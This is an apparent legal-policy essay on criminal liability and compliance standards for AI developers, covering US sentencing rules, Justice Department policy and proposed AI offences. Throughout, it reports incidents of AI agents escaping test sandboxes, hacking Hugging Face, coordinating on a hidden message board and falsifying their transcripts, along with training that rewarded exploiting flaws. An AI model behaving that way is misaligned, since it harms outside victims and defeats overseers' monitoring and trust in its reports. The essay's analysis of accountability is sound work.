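Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) lists the minimum requirements for an effective programme. The company must:

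- set standards and controls that can reasonably be expected to reduce crime
- have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior manager with overall responsibility for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board
- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority
- train directors, managers and staff
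- monitor for crime, evaluate the programme itself, and let staff report suspicions without fear of retaliation
- reward compliance, and discipline both offenders and people who failed to take reasonable steps to stop them
- respond to any crime it detects, and change the programme if necessary to prevent another.

The company must also keep reassessing which crimes its business makes likely. A single crime does not prove that the programme was ineffective, but a second, similar crime creates doubt about whether it was effective.

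Suppose a court convicts an AI developer with 2,000 employees of a hacking offence that recklessly caused another company a loss of $20 million. The judge first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the developer's gain, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) raised the table's figures by roughly a third for inflation, for offences from November 1, 2026. A hacking offence with a $20 million loss would typically be at level 26 or 27 before other adjustments, for which the new table sets $9 million or $10 million. The loss is larger, so the base fine is $20 million, as it would be under the old table, which still applies to earlier offences. The table's figure would exceed $20 million only from level 30 in the new version and level 31 in the old one.

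The judge then works out a culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points. This one gets 4 more because it has at least 1,000 employees and a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. With a score of 9, the fine range is 1.8 to 3.6 times the base fine. An effective programme takes off 3 points. Reporting the offence promptly, before exposure or an investigation is imminent, takes off 5 if the company also cooperates fully and accepts responsibility.

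| Credit | Score | Multipliers | Range of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | $36 million to $72 million |
| Effective programme only | 6 | 1.2 to 2.4 | $24 million to $48 million |
| Prompt reporting only | 4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | $16 million to $32 million |
| Both | 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | $4 million to $8 million |

A separate statute normally caps the fine at twice the gain or loss, making the cap $40 million here, so the developer could face the higher amounts only if the court convicted it on several counts. It would also have to compensate the victim, but the Guidelines do not treat compensation as punishment.

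But this developer would probably not get the 3 points for its programme. A company loses that credit if a senior executive was involved in the offence, and a senior executive's involvement is what raised the score to 9 in the example. It also loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence or if the person running the programme was involved. If someone lower down with substantial authority was involved, the judge presumes that the programme was ineffective unless the company shows otherwise.

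A company whose senior people were involved in an offence can still get credit for its compliance programme if it meets four conditions. The people running the programme must report directly to the board, none of them may have been involved in the offence, the programme must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, and the company must have reported it promptly. Such a company will usually also earn the 5 points for reporting, unless it refuses to cooperate or to accept responsibility. In these cases, the programme credit mostly adds to the credit that companies get for reporting themselves.

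"Wilfully ignorant" also covers more here than the wilful blindness that can replace knowledge at trial. It includes an executive who knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate but did not investigate. If a head of security read about agents on an unauthorised message board and made no inquiries, they might not be guilty of anything, but the company could still lose its credit if a crime followed.

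Judges rarely apply the Guidelines' fine provisions to organisations and hardly ever give the credit for an effective compliance programme. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* shows that courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, only 33% of them under these provisions. Environmental crimes, which the provisions do not cover, were the most common type. In the first three decades of the Guidelines, judges gave the credit to just 11 of nearly 5,000 organisations. Most of the others had no programme. Companies with good programmes also probably seldom reach sentencing, because prosecutors settle with them or drop the case.

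### A reason not to charge

An American company can be convicted for almost any crime an employee commits on the job, so much depends on which companies prosecutors choose to charge. Prosecutors use the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which groups dozens of sample questions under three main ones: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function effectively, and whether it works in practice. The guidance sets no "rigid formula". Prosecutors assess the programme both at the time of the crime and at the time of the charging decision, so a company can improve its position after the crime. Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential* reports that the guidance was still used in assessments in spring 2026, and that a Justice Department official had advised companies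 to start making improvements as soon as they understand what went wrong, without waiting for settlement talks.

The 2024 version added questions about AI. A Justice Department speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance* traces them to an announcement by Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, that prosecutors would consider how companies reduce the risk of AI misuse. Prosecutors now ask how AI affects a company's ability to obey criminal law and how the company assesses that effect, how it limits unintended consequences, whether it has controls to keep AI to its intended purpose, and what baseline of human decision-making it measures AI against. The questions seem to have been written mainly for businesses that use AI, but they fit developers too. For example, OpenAI intended its agents to solve exercises in a sandbox, so a prosecutor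 would ask what controls it had to keep them to that purpose.

Some of the more general questions prosecutors ask may be harder for developers to answer, such as whether a company has learned from its own mistakes and those of others in its industry. Any frontier AI developer that runs hacking tests should therefore be able to say what it changed after the Hugging Face incident, even if its own agents have never escaped.

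The rewards for companies that report their own crimes have also become clearer. The Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its self-reporting policy in May 2025, and on March 10, 2026, the department adopted a similar policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that the 2026 policy replaced the separate policies of the department's divisions and of the US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district.

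The National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes three tiers. In the top tier, prosecutors decline to charge a company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes its problems in time. Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes an exception for certain aggravating circumstances. The middle tier is for near misses, such as a company that reported in good faith but too late. According to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, these companies get an agreement not to prosecute lasting less than three years, no outside monitor, and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range. The developer in the example would pay $9 million to $18 million instead of at least $36 million. In the lowest tier, prosecutors have more discretion over the form of the settlement and the fine.

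Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains that to qualify for the top tier, a company must disclose its misconduct, find the root cause, have an effective compliance programme based on its risks, discipline those responsible and keep its records. If an employee raises the problem internally, the company has 120 days to disclose it, according to JD Supra's *One Policy For All*.

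The policy favours companies that find their own problems. If the break-ins of 2026 had been crimes, Anthropic would have been well placed, because it discovered its incidents itself. OpenAI's position would have been weaker, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI noticed it. To benefit from the policy, both companies would also have had to report to the Justice Department, because publishing a post-mortem is not enough.

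When American prosecutors decline a case, no judge reviews the decision, whereas a British judge must approve every deferred prosecution agreement. The Justice Department can also change its policy at any time, so a developer planning its safety spending over several years can't be sure that the next attorney general will reward that spending.

### What an AI developer would have to show

A compliance programme is meant to prevent crime, but much of a developer's safety practice has a different purpose. For example, a developer may check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon in order to prevent a disaster, but skipping the check would not necessarily be a crime. Under current law, a prosecutor would therefore care about safety practice mainly where it could have prevented a recognised offence, such as hacking, misuse of personal data or manslaughter. In those cases,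 the general criteria for judging compliance programmes are fairly easy to apply to what developers do.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are a form of risk assessment. The developer would have to show that it ran them before giving a model more freedom, repeated them as models improved, and changed its precautions in response to the results. But the tests can themselves be dangerous, as they were at OpenAI, so a well-designed programme would include a separate assessment of each hacking test, covering what the agents might attack if they got out and how quickly anyone would notice.

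Sealed test environments serve the same purpose for an AI developer as internal controls do for a bank. A written rule that tests must run offline would count for little without evidence that someone had checked that they did. Anthropic could probably have discovered that its test machines were online by trying to open an outside web page. British and American criteria also cover a company's contractors, such as the firm that built Anthropic's test environments. The developer should be able to produce a contract that specifies who was responsible for isolating the machines, and a record of its own checks.

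OpenAI would find it hardest to show that the monitoring part of its programme worked in practice, because it did not use its monitoring software on the hacking tests. A developer would also need logs that its agents cannot alter, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

Prosecutors also ask whether key staff know when and how to escalate concerns. For an AI developer, that means someone with the authority to stop a test or a release must be told about warnings and be reachable at night. The best evidence would be a record of tests this person has stopped, preferably including an expensive one. A developer that has never stopped anything may have been lucky, or the person responsible may lack the power to do so in practice.

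After an incident, the company has to address the cause. OpenAI's repairs in early July dealt with the route the agents had taken, but not with why they were looking for one. A serious root-cause analysis would have to cover both the sandbox and the training, in which OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models that exploited flaws.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

None of these criteria specifies how much a company must do. A bank can check its anti-money-laundering controls against detailed regulations and decades of regulators' decisions. There is no equivalent benchmark for how hard a sandbox should be to escape, or for how many of an agent's actions a monitor must check.

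The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 are general standards that describe how to organise AI risk management but do not specify which risks are too high. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more detailed, but it largely leaves developers to define the level of risk they will accept.

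Under the Sentencing Guidelines, judges must consider industry practice, and failing to follow it counts against a company. Developers' own frameworks could therefore become the measure of what is reasonable. Relying on industry practice works well in an industry with thousands of companies and an active regulator, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If none of them monitored its hacking tests, each could say that it had followed industry practice. A developer that promised more than the others and fell short could look worse in court than one that had promised little.

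Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. They argue that courts could use voluntary frameworks such as NIST's in the same way, as evidence of what a careful developer would do whatever its competitors do. The monitor that OpenAI left off resembles the radio. OpenAI already had it, and running it would surely have cost little compared with what happened.

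The tugboat's owner, however, faced only a claim for damages. In a criminal case, it matters more that companies can know in advance what the law requires. Jurors would hear from rival experts and know exactly how the escape happened, and would then have to decide whether a sandbox had been good enough months earlier. They could probably do this for a missing monitor, but it would be much harder for a subtle flaw in software that the whole industry used.

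### Ways to set a standard

The most direct solution is for legislators to write the standard themselves, for example by requiring live monitoring of every hacking test or an independent check that the machines are offline. Companies would then know what to do and prosecutors what to prove. But such rules age quickly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Ball (2025) points out that regulators set thresholds for identifying powerful models without anticipating reasoning models, which get much of their ability from training after the initial phase. Ball therefore prefers rules for companies to rules for particular models.

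Ball's objection applies less to a compromise in Italian workplace safety law. A 2008 statute requires courts to presume that a programme meets the legal requirements if it follows one of two named standards, one Italian and one British. This lets technical experts write the detailed requirements, but the company must still prove that it applied the programme effectively. A similar presumption for AI would need a standard good enough to name in a statute, which does not yet exist, and legislators would have to keep developers from dominating the committee that writes it.

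Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, put more weight on documentation. Their model is aviation, where companies that write aircraft software must document it throughout its life and be able to trace each requirement through to the finished code, so that regulators can audit it. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to record their risk decisions and the reasons for them, and they argue that this would also protect careful companies from liability. Such records would help in court, because under the British rule a developer with no record of why it left a monitor off would struggle to prove that this was reasonable.

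But a record shows only what a company decided, and the decision may still have been a bad one. Kierans and colleagues are aware of this and cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Someone would still have to set a standard, though documentation duties would make it easier to apply.

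Ball would have private certifiers judge whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise and oversee several certifiers, and developers could choose whether to sign up. Those that met the standard would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Certifiers could update their requirements faster than a legislature could, and competition between them might reveal which methods work. However, developers might choose the most lenient certifier, as banks could shop around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

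The protection Ball proposes would not cover what happened at Hugging Face, because no customer misused anything and the immunity is from civil claims. Extending the idea to criminal law by letting a certified developer claim the reasonable-procedures defence automatically would be a mistake, because a certifier might have approved OpenAI's monitoring software without knowing that the company did not use it on its most dangerous tests. Spanish prosecutors take a better approach, treating a certificate as one piece of evidence, but not proof, that a programme was effective. A few fixed legal requirements, with mandatory records to show whether the developer met them, would help a court more than any certificate.

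## New offences proposed for AI developers

Most existing offences would require a prosecutor to find a human who committed the crime at Hugging Face, and there probably isn't one. Some proposals would solve this by counting the AI's act as the company's own. Others would punish the company for failing to prevent harm, or for building or running an AI carelessly. Most of these proposals would probably cover OpenAI, but some would also make a developer guilty even if it had taken every sensible precaution.

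### Treating the AI as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, wants to fix the American attribution rule. As Slabe describes his proposal, Diamantis rejects the premise that a company can act only through human beings. A company that controls an AI and benefits from its work would be responsible for the AI's acts as if they were its own. The existing law on employees' crimes would then apply, and judges could make this change without Congress.

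A serious crime also requires a state of mind, and Diamantis would let courts infer one from patterns of harmful conduct. If a lender's software turned down qualified applicants from one ethnic group month after month, and the lender kept using it, a court could conclude that the company meant to discriminate, even if no employee did.

A blunter proposal, circulated online after the break-in, would make anyone who deploys a model criminally liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Where a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. Under this rule, OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face, and its agents' written reasoning would be the main evidence.

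One objection is that software has no intentions for a court to find. Slabe accepts that an AI can act, but not that it has a state of mind. He also thinks the patterns Diamantis relies on would be hard to prove, and notes that METR has described such an investigation as complex and expensive.

Defenders could reply that nobody can observe a human's intentions directly either. Jurors infer them from what people did, wrote and stood to gain, without needing a theory of consciousness. In some ways an AI is easier to study. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and a few refused, which gives investigators far more behaviour to compare than one human hacker would. Researchers can also put a model back into the same situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

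This reply is weaker when a single agent does one harmful thing, because one act doesn't establish a pattern. Experiments can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Still, the difficulty of proof seems less serious than another of Slabe's objections, that the company's precautions would have no bearing on its guilt.

Under American law, a company's precautions are already no defence when an employee commits a crime, but in those cases a person has done something wrong. If the law treated an AI like an employee, a company could be guilty even though nobody there did anything wrong. A developer whose agents escaped through a flaw that no expert had foreseen would be as guilty as one that ignored alarms. The careful developer would have to rely on prosecutors' discretion not to charge it.

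Diamantis's benefit condition could also be hard to apply in this case. OpenAI benefited from the test, but not from the attack, which could not have improved any scores. A court would have to decide whether it is enough for a company to benefit from its AI's work in general. It probably should be, because otherwise a company would escape liability for misbehaviour that benefits no one.

Weigend also wants to hold companies responsible for their robots, but he rejects the idea that a robot can be guilty. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch disagree, arguing that the law could treat some AIs as capable of showing too little regard for other people's interests. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder think guilt is something that society attributes to people and could come to attribute to robots. Weigend replies that today's robots can't make free decisions or connect a punishment with something they did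 earlier, whereas a company can, through its managers, be deterred, compensate its victims and change how it works.

Weigend therefore bases his own model on negligence by the company. This fits the break-in better than Diamantis's proposal does, because it makes the missing monitor and the earlier warnings central to the case. He considers corporate guilt in general a product of pragmatism more than of consistent legal theory. In Germany, where he works, a draft law on corporate responsibility failed in 2021 because the governing parties could not agree on it.

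### Failing to prevent harm by an AI

Slabe proposes a new offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold in the statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company would escape conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe borrowed the structure from Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, but dropped the requirement that someone first commit a crime.

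"Deployed" would include using a system inside the company. This is essential because an offence that covered only products on the market would have missed the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer, all of which happened during tests. However, the defendant must also have developed the system, so the offence might not cover a business that runs somebody else's model without supervision.

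The threshold would decide many cases, and Slabe doesn't propose a figure. Under the federal hacking statute, losses of $5,000 within a year are enough for some of the heavier penalties, and victims can count the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Hugging Face rebuilt servers and hired forensic specialists, so its losses surely exceeded $5,000. California's transparency law for frontier developers, by contrast, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the break-ins that developers have disclosed came close to that scale.

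A low threshold seems better for an offence meant to change how developers run tests, because a developer may cause many small incidents before it causes a large one. The legislature would also have to decide whether to add up harm to different victims. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, and most of them probably lost very little. The hacking statute already lets federal prosecutors combine losses from related attacks, and a new offence could do the same.

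Any threshold makes guilt depend partly on luck. Two developers could run the same test with the same monitor switched off, and only the one whose agents escaped would have committed a crime. Luck matters elsewhere in criminal law too, since dangerous drivers face more severe punishment if they kill somebody. But under Slabe's offence, a prosecutor would also have had to wait until somebody was harmed, whereas a safety duty like the one British employers have would have applied before any harm occurred.

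### Which harms, and who caused them?

Slabe's offence is based on harm, so prosecutors would not have to fit an AI's behaviour into a definition that legislators wrote for human criminals. But much harm is lawful, as when an AI agent finds cheaper suppliers for one shop and this bankrupts a competitor. The statute would therefore need to list the harms it covers, perhaps death, injury, damage to computer systems and the taking of private data.

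It would be easy to prove that OpenAI's agents caused the damage at Hugging Face. Defence lawyers could point to Hugging Face's software flaws and its users' exposed credentials, but a burglar is still responsible even if the victim left a window open.

Causation is much harder to establish when a person does the harm with an AI's help. Courts usually hold that someone's free and informed decision to commit a crime breaks the causal chain between earlier help and the harm. Slabe would avoid this problem by also covering harm to which an AI "materially contributed". A prosecutor could then argue that a chatbot contributed to a shooting by advising the gunman, without proving that anyone at the developer wanted him to succeed.

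Much would depend on the meaning of "materially". A chatbot that explains something any library book also explains has arguably contributed very little, but it has contributed more if it adapts the advice to one person's plan over several weeks. Jurors could probably decide the clear cases, but developers would want to know in advance what counts as material, and their lawyers might tell them to refuse many harmless questions. Legislators who mainly worry about agents acting on their own could avoid the problem by covering only harm that an AI causes directly.

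### Would the US Constitution allow the reversed burden?

Under Slabe's offence, the company would have to prove that it had been careful. This seems to conflict with *In re Winship* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove every fact necessary to a crime beyond reasonable doubt. But a legislature has some freedom to decide which facts are part of the crime and which are part of a defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Court let New York require a man accused of murder to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, which would have reduced the crime to manslaughter. The disturbance was not part of the state's definition of murder. Ten years later, the Court let Ohio require the accused to prove self-defence.

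Congress could similarly define the crime as causing serious harm with an AI and make reasonable care a defence. The Court has said that such redrafting has limits, but not exactly where they are. The approach is safest if Congress could have punished the same conduct without offering the defence, and Slabe's offence would then require no fault.

Slabe is right that the Supreme Court presumes a fault requirement when penalties are severe. But that presumption is a rule for interpreting statutes, and Congress can override it by writing clearly. Courts have disagreed on whether the Constitution forbids severe punishment without fault. In 1985 a federal appeals court threw out a felony charge against a man who had sold a necklace made from the talons of protected birds, because the offence required no proof of fault and carried up to two years in prison. The next year another appeals court upheld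 the same law. Companies cannot go to prison, so Slabe's offence would probably survive a constitutional challenge if it only fined them, but it would be more vulnerable if executives could be imprisoned for it.

Slabe's American precedents support his proposed offence less than he suggests, because neither makes a defendant prove its own innocence. He cites the cases on responsible corporate officers, but under *Park* an officer who claimed to have been powerless only had to produce some evidence of this, and the prosecution still had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent the violation. He also cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024, but prosecutors must prove that such a failure was wilful. The stronger argument for his proposal comes from *Patterson*.

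If the courts objected, Congress could follow *Park* and require the company only to produce evidence of its precautions, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. This would hurt prosecutors less than Slabe's defence of the reversed burden suggests. Slabe argues that the company holds the evidence, but a grand jury can subpoena its logs and messages, and companies have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold them. The reversed burden is much less of a problem in the UK, because the Court of Appeal accepted one for health and safety offences in 2002.

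The burden of proof might not decide OpenAI's case. OpenAI has said publicly that it did not run its monitoring software on the hacking tests, and it would need a good explanation for this under either rule. The burden would matter more in a case like Anthropic's, where a developer and its contractor misunderstood each other about whether machines were online. If the evidence left jurors unsure who should have checked, they would convict under Slabe's rule and acquit under the ordinary one.

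Slabe, who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia, doesn't expect many convictions. He wants the prospect of having to defend their safeguards in public to make developers change their practice. Winning every case therefore matters less, but the threat of prosecution must be credible.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The most prominent American proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the federal hacking statute. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026. Reports differ on whether it has been introduced. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) says the senators had announced plans to introduce it. Hawley's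 press release, which Targeted News Service carried, also speaks of announcing the legislation. Congress does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December.

This bill is easy to confuse with Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. Warner formally introduced his bill on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, and cited the incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But he had released a draft in June, and the bill's full title refers to access, gatekeepers and nondiscriminatory transfer, not to hacking.

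Hawley and Murphy's bill would create criminal and civil liability for the operators and developers of AI agents, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that gives the fullest account of the proposal. Operators, who run an agent, would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

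It makes sense to separate developers from operators, because they control different things. The developer decides how to train the model and which safeguards to build in. The operator chooses the agent's task, gives it access to tools and can monitor what it does. If a business removed an agent's safeguards and used it to attack a competitor, it would be unfair to blame only the developer. The distinction would not have protected OpenAI at Hugging Face, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

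As a developer, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they hacked, and its competitors have been on notice since the summer. The knowledge requirement would therefore exclude very few cases, and most trials would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would point to its sandbox and its repairs in early July, and the prosecution would point to the missing monitor. If the bill follows the normal rule, the prosecution would have to prove that the precautions were unreasonable, whereas Slabe would require OpenAI to prove that they were reasonable.

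The bill will also have to specify how much fault it requires. Roll Call reports that Hawley spoke of making AI companies liable for "reckless design" and users for "reckless deployment". But someone who should have known about a danger and did not is negligent, not reckless, and the difference could decide a case against OpenAI, whose leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

A recklessness standard is the safer choice if the penalty is a criminal record for hacking, since the statute's main offence currently requires intent. A negligence standard would probably do more for safety, because leaders would not benefit from failing to hear about problems. Legislators could use both standards by making negligence a lesser offence for which only the company can be fined.

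The rule for operators is harder to apply as 葉 describes it, because knowing that an agent will do something recklessly has no clear meaning unless the court treats the agent as having a state of mind. Roll Call's version avoids this problem by requiring that the operator's own deployment be reckless. The prosecution would then focus on OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about before resuming, so a conviction on this basis seems doubtful.

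According to 葉, the bill would give powers to both federal and state attorneys general. States often bring civil cases under federal consumer laws, but federal prosecutors normally handle federal crimes, so the states' role would probably be civil. Murphy wants executives to face personal consequences and said that those whose products cause damage might even go to prison, although a prosecutor would presumably still have to prove that the individual executive was at fault.

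Such a law is open to Leonard Bailey's objection, reported by Johnson, that it would treat AI agents differently from other software. An ordinary program that spread out of control and did the same damage would not be covered. But ordinary programs rarely choose their own targets or invent a way out of a sandbox, which seems a good enough reason for a special rule.

The bill's prospects look poor. According to Roll Call, Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. The day before his hearing, AI executives at the White House signed a list of safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed the need to keep up with China.

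### Offences for dangerous chatbots

Proposals about chatbots have advanced further, mainly because they protect children. Hawley and several colleagues from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. Its official purpose, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *S. 3062* (2025), is to make chatbots verify users' ages and disclose certain facts, but the bill also contains criminal penalties. Sun Times News' *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to protect kids from AI Chatbots passes committee* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously. The committee's version would impose these penalties on companies whose chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors, or solicited minors to harm themselves or commit violence. The bill does not appear to have become law.

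The original text of the GUARD Act would make it an offence to design or supply a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses such a risk to minors, with a fine of up to $100,000 per offence. Prosecutors wouldn't have to decide what the chatbot intended, because the offence lies in the human decision to build or supply it. A similar offence for AI agents that hack could punish a company for running a test that it knew might endanger outsiders. But a fine of $100,000 would be too small to deter a frontier AI developer unless prosecutors could charge it with many offences.

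Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. The state legislature's next regular session starts in March 2027. Under existing law, an accomplice generally has to want the crime to succeed, which is why his case over the university shooting looks weak. New penalties would help him only if they required less than that. If prosecutors had to prove that staff knew a chatbot might help violent users and did nothing reasonable about it, they could look for evidence in the company's safety policies. A law that required proof only that the chatbot helped would let Florida convict companies without proving they were at fault. Neither version would be likely to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, since the agents were not helping anyone else to commit a crime.

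In Britain, members of the House of Lords also tried to use the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to supply unsafe chatbots. The government preferred to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act 2023, and the proposed offence seems to have been dropped before the bill became law. Under the 2023 Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue without proving that anyone committed a crime. For a large developer, this is a much bigger threat than the GUARD Act's fines, although it does not carry the condemnation of a criminal conviction.

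### Should a careful company be liable?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would make developers liable for harm however careful they had been, but under civil rather than criminal law. Slabe summarises his argument as putting frontier AI development in the same class as keeping wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it injures a neighbour, even if the cage was well built. Weil has also argued for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an accident suggests that something far worse could have happened. He reasons that a developer could never pay for a true catastrophe, so it should pay for the risk earlier.

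OpenAI would owe damages under Weil's rule without any argument about its sandbox, but only if Hugging Face sued, which it chose not to do. A prosecutor can act without the victim's permission, which is an advantage of criminal law in an industry where smaller companies depend on larger ones. However, a legislature could get much the same result by letting a public authority sue.

Several American proposals would make civil claims easier. The *AI LEAD Act*, published on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers and would allow claims under federal law. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties most need this help because they never agreed to a contract with the developer. According to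 LaCasse, Georgetown professor Paul Ohm suggested to the senators that victims should be able to sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an agent attacks them. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) sees a general trend towards holding the people and companies behind an agent accountable, and cites California's law against blaming an AI's autonomy.

Some people would go further than Weil and convict companies without requiring proof of fault. They argue that the developer is in the best position to prevent harm, and that outsiders can't reliably judge its precautions. A jury deciding whether those precautions were reasonable may be impressed by thick policy documents, but such documents are no defence under strict liability. Strict liability also pushes developers to look for better safeguards than the industry currently uses.

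Slabe answers that a conviction is supposed to condemn. If courts convict companies that could prove they did everything right, people will come to see such convictions as a routine part of doing business, and a conviction will then do less harm to a careless company. He also worries that strict rules would discourage useful work on AI, which has many beneficial uses. Society loses little if such rules deter some transport of nuclear waste, because that activity has one narrow purpose.

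His second point also applies to Weil's proposal, because damages make AI development more expensive too. But in a civil case the cost is roughly proportional to the harm, and there is a good argument that a developer should bear it rather than a stranger whose servers its agents broke into. His first point is more convincing. Damages can achieve nearly everything that supporters of liability without fault want, and a conviction adds blame, which a careful company does not deserve.

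Criminal liability without fault would be more defensible for narrow duties that a company can always meet. Slabe himself would accept strict regulatory liability for missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. A rule requiring live monitoring of every hacking test would impose a similar duty. OpenAI would have broken such a rule before any agent reached the internet, and a prosecutor would not have had to prove what its staff knew, what its agents intended or how much Hugging Face lost.

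The proposals would lead to quite different trials over the same break-in, but most of the results below depend on details that legislators have not settled yet.

| Proposal | Act | Fault | Defence | Penalty | Likely result for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantis: AI as employee | Crime by an AI that the company controls and benefits from | Inferred from patterns of harm | Precautions do not count | That of the underlying crime | Guilty, if benefiting from the test is enough |
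| Judging the AI's own intent | Crime by an AI that the company deployed | The AI's intent | Precautions do not count | That of the underlying crime | Guilty, if jurors accept that an AI can have intent |
| Weigend: organisational fault | Harmful act by an AI that the company controls and benefits from | Company's negligence | Adequate oversight | Depends on the country | Probably guilty |
| Slabe: failure to prevent harm | Harm above a threshold, caused by an AI that the company developed and deployed | Presumed unless the company disproves it | Reasonable precautions and due diligence | Fine, probation, or an order to withdraw a model | Probably guilty, if the threshold is low |
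| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Hacking by an agent without reasonable safeguards | Negligence or recklessness, depending on the final text | Reasonable safeguards | Criminal penalties and damages | Quite possibly guilty under negligence, less likely under recklessness |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Running an agent that hacks | Knowledge or recklessness | Good reason to think the agent was contained | Criminal penalties and damages | Doubtful |
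| GUARD Act, as introduced | Designing or supplying a chatbot that endangers minors | Knowledge or recklessness about the risk | No knowledge or reckless disregard of the risk | Up to $100,000 per offence | Does not apply |
| Florida's plan | AI product aids or abets a crime | Still to be decided | Still to be decided | New criminal penalties | Probably does not apply |
| Weil: strict civil liability | Harm caused by frontier AI | None | Precautions do not count | Damages, sometimes punitive | Must pay if Hugging Face sues |

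## How the threat of prosecution changes what a developer spends, tests and records

Most proposals for new offences do not specify the size of the penalty. The size matters because a company guided by money will compare the cost of a precaution with the penalty it can expect if it does not take that precaution. On that basis, most of the fines available today are far too small to justify an expensive safety measure. Larger fines would encourage some precautions but could discourage others, because a developer that looks harder for problems also collects evidence that could convict it.

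### When does a precaution pay?

A precaution saves the company money if:

cost < (fall in the probability of an incident) × (chance that an incident leads to a conviction) × (penalty)

Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year on better containment, which would cut the yearly risk of a serious break-in by its agents from 10% to 4%, and that one break-in in ten leads to a conviction. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The spending would lower the yearly chance of a conviction by 0.6 percentage points (6 percentage points × 10%), so it would pay for itself only if the penalty exceeded about $8.3 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.006).

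For society, the same measure is worth buying if a break-in would cause more than about $833 million of harm ($50 million ÷ 0.06). For the developer, it is worth buying only if the penalty is more than ten times that amount, because the developer expects to escape punishment for nine incidents out of ten. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) states the usual solution, which is to set the penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection.

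The formula assumes that the precaution does not affect the company's chances in court, but under a failure-to-prevent offence it would. If the containment measure gave the developer a complete defence, it would remove the whole 1% yearly chance of a conviction, and the break-even penalty would fall to $5 billion. If omitting the measure also raised the chance of conviction after an incident to 50%, the break-even penalty would fall to $1 billion.

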